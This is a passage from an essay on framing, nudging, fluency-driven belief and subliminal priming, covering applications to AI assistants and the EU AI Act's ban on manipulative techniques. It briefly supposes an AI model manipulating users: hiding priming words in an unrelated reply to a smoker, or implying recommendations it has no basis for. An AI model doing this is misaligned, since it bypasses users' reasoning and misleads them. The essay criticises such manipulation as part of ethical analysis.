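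Ballot order is a harder case. Candidates at the top of the list gain a small advantage, even in Australia, where officials draw the order by lot. By one estimate, 0.7 percent of Australian voters number the candidates from top to bottom. A random order is not a recommendation, so these voters seem to be responding to something that is not a reason. Levy accepts this but says the mechanism is misfiring, much as conscious reasoning goes wrong when given a false premise. He adds that the effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people set the cue aside when they have better information.

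This reply depends on what counts as "misfiring". Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy's conclusion but points out that an advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. To call this a misfire, Levy needs to explain how the mechanism normally works, and describing it as fast, automatic and unconscious does not do that. Without such an explanation, he could call any counterexample a misfire.

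Researchers could test whether patients treat the wording as a recommendation by telling them that a coin toss had decided whether their leaflet gave survival or mortality figures. Patients who had treated it as a recommendation should then stop responding to it. If the effect stayed the same size, testimony would be a poor explanation, although the wording might still be drawing attention to real advantages and risks. The experiments in which researchers told people about a default do not settle this, because an announced default can still be a recommendation.

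The philosopher John Doris proposes a different test, on which an influence defeats a person's agency if they would not recognise it as a reason once they knew about it. The result depends on how the influence is described. Few patients would say that they chose surgery because the surgeon used the word "survive", but many might say that they chose it because the surgeon seemed to favour it. Levy rejects the test because he sees no reason to think that people can tell by introspection whether a process responds to reasons. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames. They also report that arguments for and against treating equivalent frames alike do little to change participants' minds, though people can be wrong about what is reasonable.

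Levy's claim is therefore plausible for some frames but weaker for framing in general. A patient is responding to a reason if they infer a recommendation from the surgeon's wording and would stop doing so on learning that a coin toss had chosen the wording. But a patient who is simply more frightened by the word "die" may not be responding to a reason, unless the fear reflects how bad the risk really is.

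### A surgeon who profits from operating

Levy's argument also depends on who chooses the frame. In an earlier article, *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), he says that a process belongs to reasoning when it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation". Responding to a surgeon's wording might meet this standard in a hospital whose surgeons speak more favourably of better operations, but is much less likely to in a clinic that earns a fee for each operation and always quotes the survival rate.

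Levy argues that a dishonest frame, like a lie, undermines autonomy by giving the person a bad reason. The fault lies in the reason, not in the kind of mental process that receives it. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had at most shown that they may threaten it in certain uses and circumstances. That may be enough to defend nudging in general, but a patient needs to know whether this surgeon's nudge threatens their autonomy.

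The comparison with lying also misses that an implied recommendation is harder to challenge. If a surgeon falsely says that 99 percent survive, the patient can check the figure and hold the surgeon to it. A surgeon who only implies a recommendation has said nothing false and can deny making one. The patient may not even notice the recommendation, and so won't ask what it was based on. So even when a frame does give a reason, it falls short of rational persuasion, because the person has little chance to examine the reason and reject it.

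Parmer's account of nudging begins with a surgeon who wants to remove a growth from a patient's throat but fears that the patient will refuse because of the pain and the months with a feeding tube. The surgeon could say that four out of five similar patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one out of five still has cancer after the surgery. Either way, the surgeon would fully explain the tube and the other difficulties.

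Parmer defines a nudge as a feature of a situation that enables someone to use a rule of thumb they are already disposed to use. A default, for example, lets someone follow the rule "if you don't know enough to choose, do nothing". Merely drawing attention to a fact does not usually count, so the surgeon's sentence is a nudge in this sense only if it enables the patient to use such a rule, for instance "accept the first treatment that sounds good enough".

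Parmer argues that people can reason well while using such rules, because nobody has the time or memory to weigh every consideration before every choice. But the rule has to suit the situation, and the person has to be able to drop it when they see a better way to decide. This leads to three requirements for a responsible nudge:

- The rule of thumb it relies on is a good one for that situation.
- Using the rule draws on the person's own view of what matters.
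- The person can set the rule aside if they think they have reason to.

Whether the third requirement is met is partly an empirical question, and Parmer knew of no study that had tested it directly. If it turned out that people's own reasons could not counteract nudges, the objection that nudging undermines self-guidance would be much stronger.

Even a nudge that meets all three requirements can be manipulative. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts the most profitable snacks by the entrance and the less profitable ones by the tills. The profitable snacks are worse but cost about the same. Many customers take the first snack that seems good enough, which is a sensible way to choose a snack, and they could easily walk on if they wanted something better. The grocer relies on their reasoning working normally and uses it to serve his own ends instead of theirs.

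A clinic that makes more money from surgery could treat patients in the same way. It is usually sensible for patients to trust a surgeon's implied recommendation, and the clinic can count on them to do so. Levy's defence of framing therefore makes Parmer's warning more serious, because frames become more useful for misleading people as people more readily treat them as honest testimony.

### Autonomy as responsiveness to evidence

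In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues offer a standard that does not depend on whether a process is conscious. They borrow the example of Pat, a 70-year-old who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. His unmarried son's children are flourishing in a stable home, but Pat can't bring himself to reconsider. The belief is his own, it fits his other values, and nobody manipulated him into it. Niker and colleagues still think Pat falls short of full autonomy in this respect, because he does not revise the belief when his experience counts against it.

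They apply this standard to lasting beliefs and values, but it can be extended to a framing effect by asking whether the effect would change if the relevant facts were different. The surgeon's sentence meets the standard only if the surgeon's choice of frame depends on how good the operation is for the patient, and the patient's response depends on how trustworthy the surgeon is. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate for every operation fails the first condition, and a patient who would be just as impressed by the same words from a salesman fails the second.

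Some evidence suggests that people care about who is influencing them. In studies by Niker and colleagues, people read short stories about everyday influences, such as a friend's suggestion or a notification from an app. Participants considered an influence less improper when it came from someone who shared their worldview, even after the researchers controlled for how familiar the source was. The researchers call this "pre-authorization" and suggest that people apply a looser "skeptical filter" to sources they have come to trust, often without having decided to trust them.

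This saves effort when the trust is deserved, but it leaves people more exposed when it is not. The studies also measured only whether an influence felt acceptable. As Niker and colleagues acknowledge, people can feel in control of a decision when they are not, so a patient's comfort with a surgeon's framing does not show that the framing respected their autonomy.

### What an AI assistant should say about the operation

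Niker and colleagues think people may already treat apps as pre-authorized, which would give software an outsized influence on their decisions. People may well extend this kind of trust to an AI assistant that answers their questions every day. Suppose one of them has lung cancer and asks the assistant about surgery.

If the assistant replies that 90 percent survive, it is hard to know what its choice of words conveys. It may have written "survive" because the question used that word, because medical leaflets often do, or because its developer trained it to sound reassuring. None of these reasons would make the frame a recommendation, but a patient used to talking with doctors may still take it as one. In all three cases the first step of Levy's argument would fail, since nobody chose the frame out of a belief that surgery was the better option. It would also fail if a company chose the frame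 to sell operations, but then the assistant would be in the position of Parmer's grocer.

The surgeon could instead state both frames: "Out of 100 people who have this operation, 90 survive it and 10 die." This adds only a few words, and the patient no longer has to subtract to get the other number. The sentence still isn't perfectly neutral, because one number has to come first. The experiments above compared one frame with the other, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect a combined sentence would remove.

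Stating facts both ways becomes more confusing as the number of facts grows. In the lung cancer case, it would turn six figures into twelve, and the students in Milan struggled with six. A frightened patient might do worse, and might lose sight of the main point, which is that surgery carries a greater risk now in exchange for a better chance of being alive in five years. The assistant would probably do better to state that trade-off in a sentence, give the risk of the operation both ways, and report later deaths as additional deaths so that nobody counts them twice. Unlike a leaflet, it could also check that the patient has understood, perhaps by asking which treatment leaves more people alive after five years.

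If Levy is right, stating both frames has another drawback, because it removes whatever recommendation the single frame conveyed. When the surgeon knows the patient's case, that recommendation may be the most useful thing the patient could hear. But the surgeon can make it openly, by saying "I would have the operation" and explaining why. The patient can then ask questions, disagree or get a second opinion. An assistant can do the same when it knows enough about the patient to have a view. When it knows nothing about the tumour, the patient's general health or how much they fear dying on the operating table, it has no basis for a recommendation and no good reason to imply one by mentioning only the survivors.

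## Statements that are easy to read: fluency, repetition and the polish of AI prose

People are more likely to accept a statement that is easy to read or understand, even when the ease has nothing to do with its truth. For example, the colour of the print in a leaflet may affect what a patient believes, although colour, unlike a surgeon's choice of words, can't hint at what the surgeon thinks. This matters for conversational AI because it can write clearly and confidently about almost anything, including things it has got wrong.

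### How ease becomes a feeling of truth

Readers take in a sentence's meaning and also sense how much effort that took. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz studies how people use this sense of effort as information. Schwarz (2023) writes that people find objects more beautiful when they are easy to perceive, and are more inclined to judge statements true when they are easy to process.

A coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more belief, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out. But a claim can also be easy to read because it is printed in high contrast or because the reader has seen it before. People are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source, so they tend to attribute it to the claim. Few would accept the argument "this was easy to read, so it is probably true" if they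 saw it written down, but the influence is subrational because they never consider the argument.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red statements stood out clearly, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones true significantly more often than chance. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

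Making a statement easier to see may do little to make people believe it. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with those of published studies, Aktepe and Heck doubted that the effect of colour contrast on belief was as robust as psychologists had thought.

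Rhyme also makes a sentence easier to process. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested 30 rhyming aphorisms. They chose ones their participants didn't know, because people might believe a familiar saying on the assumption that it has lasted for a reason. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* describes how they removed each rhyme by replacing the last word with a synonym. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", for instance, became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour.

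The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to separate an aphorism's form from its meaning. Telling people about a default weakened its effect much less, so the effect of rhyme may be easier to set aside. Readers can hear a rhyme once someone mentions it, but they can't easily tell how much of their confidence in an ordinary paragraph comes from its style.

### Repetition

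Repetition is the best-supported source of misleading ease. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher and colleagues read people forty statements, some true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some false (the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947). In a later session, participants heard twenty of these again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, note that this happens even when people don't recognise a statement as one they have heard before. In those cases, they can't be reasoning that they heard it from two sources.

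Repeating a statement makes it seem more true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) found that 96 percent of studies reported significant results, so the literature is probably missing some failures. After correcting for missing results, Ye and colleagues estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. That would be a little over half a point on a seven-point scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

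Results varied a good deal between studies. The effect averaged 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines, which people may read more warily. Neither the truth of a statement nor its exact wording made a significant difference. Repeating the gist of a claim worked at least as well as repeating it word for word, although only 16 of the 366 measurements concerned gist. An AI assistant that repeats a mistake in new words each time would therefore probably still make people more likely to believe it. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports experiments in which perceived truth kept rising as people saw statements up to 27 times.

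### How much prior knowledge protects people

Repetition can make a false statement more believable even to people who know the correct answer, according to *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Lisa Fazio and colleagues, 2015). Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects people only when they don't know the answer, so repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" should do nothing to someone who has learned about the Pacific. The paper challenged this assumption by comparing two models of what people do when they judge a statement.

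In the first model, people search their memory and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the second, they sometimes answer "true" because the statement feels easy, and search their memory only when they haven't done so. Let *K* be the probability that a search succeeds, and *F* the probability of relying on ease when it comes into play. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, show how the models differ by comparing two rates. The hit rate is how often people call true statements "true", and the false-alarm rate is how often they call false statements "true". The gap between the two measures how well people tell truth from falsehood:

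- If knowledge comes first, the gap is *K*.
- If ease comes first, the gap is (1 − *F*) × *K*.

Suppose a person's memory search succeeds 60 percent of the time, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3. In the first model, the gap stays at 60 percentage points, so the person says "true" more often but is no worse at telling true statements from false ones. In the second, the gap falls from 54 points to 42, so repetition makes the person's knowledge less useful to them.

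Fazio's data fitted the second model, but later work has reopened the question. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) proposes a refined version of the first model in which people can recognise true statements more easily than they reject false ones. It fitted existing data about as well as the second model, and two new experiments with 324 people, which included obviously false statements, favoured it. In three experiments of their own, Schmidt and Heck found some support for the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood, but they couldn't reject the first model once they let knowledge differ between true and false statements.

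Even if people consult their knowledge before relying on how easy a claim is to process, that knowledge protects them only partially. A person may know a fact but fail to recall it when they see a false claim, and can then judge the claim by how easy it is to process. Repetition also increased belief in climate-sceptical claims among people who endorse climate science. An expert reading an AI's answer outside working hours, or halfway down a long page, may be more susceptible to these effects than one would expect from their qualifications.

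### Length and confidence in AI answers

The experiments on colour, rhyme and repetition mostly used single sentences, but an AI's answer may include several paragraphs of explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) studied how such explanations affect trust. Models answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and participants judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigns to an answer.

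People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than these readers did, so the explanations left out useful information about the answers' reliability. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Processing fluency doesn't obviously explain this last finding, since a long explanation takes more effort to read. People may treat length as a sign of knowledge or care. This is often reasonable with a human writer, because it is hard to write at length about a subject one doesn't understand, but a model can easily produce the extra paragraphs. In the audit of smoking advice by Yousefi and colleagues, some models wrote far more than others. If length has the same effect there, smokers using the wordier models would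 trust the advice more for a reason unrelated to its quality.

More accurate models have since replaced the ones that Steyvers and colleagues tested. If people's trust stays the same, higher accuracy narrows the gap between trust and reliability. But higher accuracy might also raise trust, leaving people less prepared for the remaining mistakes.

### Clear writing and credible mistakes

These findings create a dilemma for a conscientious developer. Respecting people as reasoners seems to require clear writing, because readers can't examine a claim they can't follow. But if clarity also makes claims more believable, the same writing that helps readers deliberate also biases them slightly towards agreeing, even when a claim is false.

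The narrower version of the argument from respect helps here because it covers only influence chosen for its effect. A developer who trains a model to use short sentences so that people can understand it has not chosen the style to persuade them. It may help to ask whether the developer would keep a feature if it improved understanding but had no effect on trust. The developer would keep short sentences and explained terms, but probably not an assured tone when the model's confidence in the answer is low.

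But a smoker who believes a false claim about a drug because it was well written is misinformed, whatever the developer intended. So it also matters whether people are right to trust fluent writing.

### When ease is a good sign of truth

Reber and Unkelbach defend reliance on fluency. They borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually gives true answers, and they set the bar at doing better than chance. Their argument is roughly this:

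1. Statements that people have met before are easier to process.
2. Most of the statements people meet are true.
3. So a statement that feels easy is more likely to be true than false.
4. So relying on ease is a reliable way of forming beliefs, even though people do it without thinking.

There is evidence that people learn from experience to associate ease of reading with truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach used text colour to vary legibility and trained some participants on easy-to-read false statements and hard-to-read true ones. When these participants later judged statements whose truth they didn't know, they trusted the hard-to-read ones more. After the same kind of training, participants also trusted repeated statements less than new ones. Reber and Unkelbach compare this to reading murder mysteries, where experienced readers know that the obvious suspect is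 never guilty.

The argument is weaker if ease of reading tracks what people already believe more closely than what is true, and it may. In experiments, 712 people found statements easier to read when they knew them to be true than when they knew them to be false. The difference disappeared for statements whose truth they didn't know. Someone raised on false claims will find more false claims easy to read, so the second premise fails for them.

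AI prose raises a different problem, which a small calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose a reader sees 200 claims, half of them true and half false, can't check any of them, and believes the ones that read easily. People wrote the first set, and those who understood their subject usually wrote more clearly than those who didn't. A model wrote the second set, all of it equally well.

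| Writer | True claims that read easily (hit rate) | False claims that read easily (false-alarm rate) | Share of easy claims that are true | Share of hard claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% | 25% |
| Model | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 50% | 50% |

With the human writers, noticing that a claim reads easily raises its chance of being true from 50 percent to 67. With the model, it changes nothing. If *p* is the share of claims that are true, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an easy claim is true:

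*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *h* and *f* are equal, they cancel out and leave *p*. The cue is then uninformative, however well or badly the model writes.

A good model is right far more than half the time, so suppose that 180 of its 200 claims are true. It still writes 90 percent of each kind, true and false, clearly. A reader who accepts every easy claim and rejects the rest will judge 164 correctly: 162 true claims accepted and 2 false ones rejected. That is well above chance, so relying on ease passes the test that Reber and Unkelbach set. But a reader who accepted everything would judge 180 correctly. The high score comes from the model's accuracy, and relying on ease lowers the score.

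This shows that when false claims are as well written as true ones, readers can't use a model's style to decide which of its claims to check, though they may still do well to trust an accurate model in general. Such polish is not evidence-responsive, in the sense applied to the surgeon's wording, because it would be the same if the facts were different. Real models may not write true and false claims equally well. But in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' own confidence was a better guide to whether answers were correct than people's judgments were, so default explanations clearly leave out a good deal of information that would help readers.

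People could perhaps learn to ignore polish in AI answers, as Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust legible statements, but those participants knew which training statements were true. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not find out for years, if ever, that the answer was wrong, and so has little to learn from.

### Putting the doubt into words

If style no longer shows which claims are doubtful, explicit statements of uncertainty can. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people's trust moved closer to that confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

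In the invented example, suppose the model writes "I'm not sure about this" beside 60 of its 100 false claims and 20 of its 100 true ones. That leaves 80 true claims and 40 false ones without a warning, the same figures as for the human writers. The reader has recovered the lost information and can weigh it consciously. This works only if the model can predict to some extent when it is likely to be wrong. If it hedged 50 claims of each kind, it would sound modest, but its warnings wouldn't help the reader distinguish true claims from false ones.

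The research on repetition also suggests that warnings need to identify the particular claims in doubt. Ye and colleagues found that general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference to the illusory truth effect. A permanent notice under a chat window that the AI can make mistakes resembles those warnings. But when researchers marked specific statements as doubtful with phrases such as "it is unlikely that", the effect reversed and people trusted these statements less than new ones, though this result rests on only seven measurements. Labels did not reliably have the same effect, and telling people afterwards which statements were false seemed to work best.

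People can also forget a doubt sooner than the claim it qualifies. In a 1992 experiment, Ian Begg and colleagues told participants that everything a man said was true and everything a woman said was false, or the reverse. Participants later rated statements from the unreliable speaker as more likely to be true than statements they had never heard. They seem to have forgotten who said what, while the statements still felt familiar. The same could happen to a user who reads "this may be outdated, but the limit is £20,000" and remembers only the £20,000. So an assistant should probably repeat the doubt whenever it repeats the figure, even though such repetition is usually bad style.

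Another remedy is friction, a deliberate pause or extra step before the reader accepts a claim. When researchers had people judge whether statements were true on first seeing them, repetition later raised perceived truth by only 0.10 standard deviations, an estimate compatible with no effect. The increase was 0.42 when people instead began with a task that didn't involve judging truth, such as rating how interesting the statements were. An assistant could similarly ask users what answer they expect, or whether a surprising figure fits with what they know. This friction prompts deliberation, so it is easier to reconcile with the argument from respect than most ways of correcting a bias.

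However, Ye and colleagues note that the method's protection appears mainly when the test follows soon after, and disappears after about two days. Users would also quickly tire of an assistant that quizzed them about every answer. The method seems best suited to a few important claims, such as the dose of a drug, where a mistake would do much more harm than a pause.

### The case against clumsy prose

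A more drastic form of friction would be to make AI prose less pleasant to read. If polish gives false claims undeserved credibility, a developer could train the model to write in a flat or slightly awkward way, hoping that people will think harder about a text that takes more effort to read.

The evidence for this is poor. Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems were in a hard-to-read font, but later researchers had difficulty replicating the result, according to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*. Aktepe and Heck found that low-contrast text slowed participants down but did not make them more sceptical.

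If awkward prose did make people more sceptical, a developer who chose it for that reason would be lowering belief through a process that readers don't notice. That would be subrational influence of the kind that the argument from respect covers, even if it aimed to protect people, as many nudges do. Readers would also believe less of everything without getting better at picking out the mistakes. If only 40 of the 100 true claims and 40 of the 100 false ones in the example read easily, an easy claim still has a 50 percent chance of being true. Awkward prose would be hardest on people reading in a second language or with little time.

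A cleverer developer might make the model write awkwardly only when it was unsure, so that ease of reading became a sign of truth again. This would inform readers in a way, but they would have to pick up the information without knowing it was there. The model could give them the same information by saying it was unsure, and they could then ask why.

No style is neutral, and defenders of clumsy prose can fairly answer that choosing to write clearly also affects belief. But clarity has another purpose, since it helps readers whether they end up accepting a claim or rejecting it, and clumsiness chosen to create doubt does not. A developer could meet the disclosure test by telling users that the model writes badly to keep them on their guard, but most users would presumably ask for the clear version with the doubtful parts marked.

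## Priming and subliminal cues: the technique that European law names first

A subliminal cue is a word, image or sound too brief or faint for people to notice. The European Union's AI Act begins its list of prohibited practices with AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". But psychologists have found little evidence that such techniques can change important decisions. This makes them an odd place for a law to start, and raises the question of whether it is wrong to try to influence someone this way even if it doesn't work.

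### From related words to slower walking

According to the theory behind associative priming, memory links related ideas, so activating one partly activates the others. In 1971 the psychologists David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people pairs of letter strings and asked whether both were real words. People answered faster for related words, such as "bread" and "butter", than for unrelated ones, such as "bread" and "doctor". The difference was less than a tenth of a second, but it is dependable.

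Words that people can't consciously see may have a similar effect, though it fades almost at once. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1996 that a hidden word influenced how people judged the next word only if the two appeared within about a tenth of a second of each other. Such a brief effect seems unlikely to steer someone's choice of pension an hour later.

Behavioural priming is the more ambitious claim that activated ideas also change what people do. In Bargh's walking experiment, students rearranged jumbled words into sentences. Those given words that suggest old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", then took about a second longer than the others to walk some ten metres down a corridor. The words were in plain view, so the cue was not subliminal, but the students supposedly did not notice its connection with their walking.

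Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012. According to Replication Index, they used a larger sample and automated timing, and did not find the effect. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walkers, and the effect appeared only in those sessions. The students may have been responding to the experimenters' behaviour instead of the words.

Reviews of the wider literature disagree. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or goal, and estimated an average effect on behaviour of about 0.35 standard deviations. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues later examined 70 close replications of priming studies. Of the 18 replications whose team included an original author, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was practically zero. The original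 authors may know better how to run these experiments, but a company would have little use for a technique that only they could make work.

The fear of subliminal advertising dates from 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages during a film. He later conceded that he had too little data to show anything. Replication Index cites an older meta-analysis that put the effect of subliminal advertising on consumer choice at *r* = .059, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all shoppers chose the advertised brand, that would mean about 53 percent of those who received the hidden message chose it, compared with 47 percent of those who did not receive it.

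An effect of six percentage points would be worth a lot to a soft drinks company, but it may not be real. Later studies found effects only under narrow conditions. In one, a hidden brand name influenced only people who were already thirsty. According to Replication Index, even these results are not robust.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The ban has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the law, although the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. A company breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if all four of these conditions hold:

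- It places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide differently.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

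The Act does not define "subliminal". The European Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to register, speech masked by other sounds, and misdirection, which means drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out that the EU's rules for broadcasters already banned subliminal advertising before the Act.

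Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or vulnerability. One of the Commission's examples is background sound that makes users anxious. A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if no person intended the manipulation, because a system can learn such techniques from its training data. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The ban will usually not cover a chatbot that merely gets facts wrong if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

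The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban extends to people who are aware of a subliminal technique but cannot resist it.

An influence must be substantial to count as material distortion. Regulators normally judge this by its effect on an average member of the group concerned, but they can look at particular individuals instead if the system tailors its messages to each user. The harm must be significant, and it may be physical, psychological or financial.

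Because of that last condition, the European Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get its users to stop smoking. Quitting may be uncomfortable, but the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. In another example, about software that teaches languages with subliminal cues, the Commission relies on the learner's free and informed consent, but it doesn't mention consent in the smoking example.

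So Article 5(1)(a) would apparently let a developer influence smokers in a way they could not notice, which is the kind of treatment that is most clearly wrong under the argument from respect. The Commission says the ban exists to protect dignity and autonomy, but it applies only when a loss of autonomy (process harm) comes with some further serious harm (outcome harm). Other laws, such as those on data protection and medical treatment, may still restrict the chatbot.

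While the ban was still a draft, Grady (2022) attacked it from the opposite side in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, calling it a response to "unfounded fears" that would hold back legitimate uses of AI. That draft covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text also covers unintended effects, and it adds visible manipulation and deception, so Grady's objection now applies to only one of the three kinds of technique.

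There is still a case for keeping the subliminal part. If the techniques do not work, banning them hardly burdens honest developers. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces, which could one day make hidden cues more effective. But keeping it may also lead regulators and the public to look for flashing images, when manipulation is more likely in an ordinary chat window.

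The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. The office can now inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and impose fines. It must publish its decisions on breaches, which should eventually show how it interprets terms such as "appreciably impairing".

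### Attempts that do not work

Suppose the company behind a quit-smoking app hides the words "throw them away" in single frames of its videos, and this has no effect on anyone. The argument from respect, as stated earlier, does not cover this case because it concerns influence that changes belief or choice. The law probably doesn't cover it either. An "objective" of distorting behaviour can satisfy the third condition, but the European Commission says a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour, and an ineffective one is unlikely to harm anybody.

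The company's attempt still seems wrong to many people. One explanation is that the company disrespected the smokers by trying to trigger a reaction when it could have given them a reason, whether or not the reaction came. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, similarly holds that manipulation always does process harm, even if the person's beliefs and behaviour stay the same.

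An attempt to get past someone's control can wrong them even if it fails. A sceptic can reply that a bad intention makes someone a worse person without wronging anybody else, as when a man spitefully sticks pins in a doll of his neighbour. That man has hardly done anything to his neighbour. But suppose a host stirs what he believes is a truth drug into a guest's coffee, and it is only sugar. The guest still has a complaint, because the host put something in the coffee to get past the guest's control over what to reveal.

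The hidden frames are more like the coffee than the doll, since the company actually shows them to the smokers. I think the smokers have a complaint, but because they kept control of their decision, it is much weaker than if the frames had worked.

The reviews of priming disagree so much that the company also could not have been sure the frames would fail. A smoker who found out about the frames would have good reason to doubt the rest of the app's advice.

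Developers also have a practical reason to prohibit attempts. They can look for an attempt in a model's instructions and transcripts, whereas measuring an effect takes an experiment with many people. A rule that applied only to techniques known to work would let a company try any untested technique.

### Evocative words

A language model that only writes text has no hidden frames, because users can read every word. It might still choose words for their associations. If priming only means activating related ideas, objecting to it would mean objecting to all speech, because every sentence activates related ideas and nobody could understand language otherwise.

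An assistant might tell a smoker that quitting "gives you your breath back" rather than that it improves lung function. The phrase is evocative, but the smoker can still question the claim. It may help them imagine a benefit they already knew about. If the phrase exaggerates that benefit, the problem is the inaccuracy, not the evocative wording.

Now suppose the smoker asks for a bus timetable, and the assistant works "fresh", "clear" and "breathe" into its reply, hoping to weaken their desire to smoke. These words support no claim about smoking, so the smoker has nothing to examine or reject. This is priming in Bargh's sense. It probably wouldn't work, but the attempt would still be objectionable. Under the disclosure test, the assistant could easily explain that it mentioned breathing in the earlier reply because the smoker had complained about the stairs, but it would struggle to justify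 its choice of words in the timetable reply.

Many loaded words fall between these examples. An assistant that calls a pension fund's fee "modest" passes on a judgement without defending it. The user can ask what "modest" means, but many will not think to. The adjective does little harm if the assistant also gives the figure and compares it with other funds' fees.

How the law would treat such wording is less clear. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as those that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Read literally, that description could cover almost any choice of words, since few readers know how much wording affects them. Recital 29 refers more narrowly to stimuli that people cannot perceive. This narrower reading makes more sense, and the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly. Visible wording could still count as manipulative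 or deceptive if it met the other conditions.

### A small loss for very many people

Suppose an assistant uses a manipulative technique that leads each of 100 million users to spend an extra euro a month. Each user loses €12 a year, and together they lose €1.2 billion. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the European Commission counts the number of people affected when it assesses whether harm is significant. Under the recital, harm may also build up over time. This suggests the ban might apply.

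But the Commission also says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". On that reading, the number of people affected can make a serious harm worse but cannot make trivial losses significant. The technique might also not meet the earlier condition, because a nudge worth one euro may not appreciably impair anyone's ability to decide. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover this case.

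The answer could change if the same small average effect were distributed differently. If the technique had no effect on most users but led one in a million to stop taking a heart drug, 100 people would be in serious danger, and each would suffer a significant harm. The ban could then apply, although a regulator would have trouble finding those 100 people and showing that the assistant had influenced them.

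Consumer law fills part of the gap. The European Commission notes that the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices have no threshold of significant harm, so they could apply if a company misled its customers into spending the extra euro. The rules do not cover techniques that shift a vote or an opinion instead of a purchase.

### Negotiation agents and persuasion in plain sight

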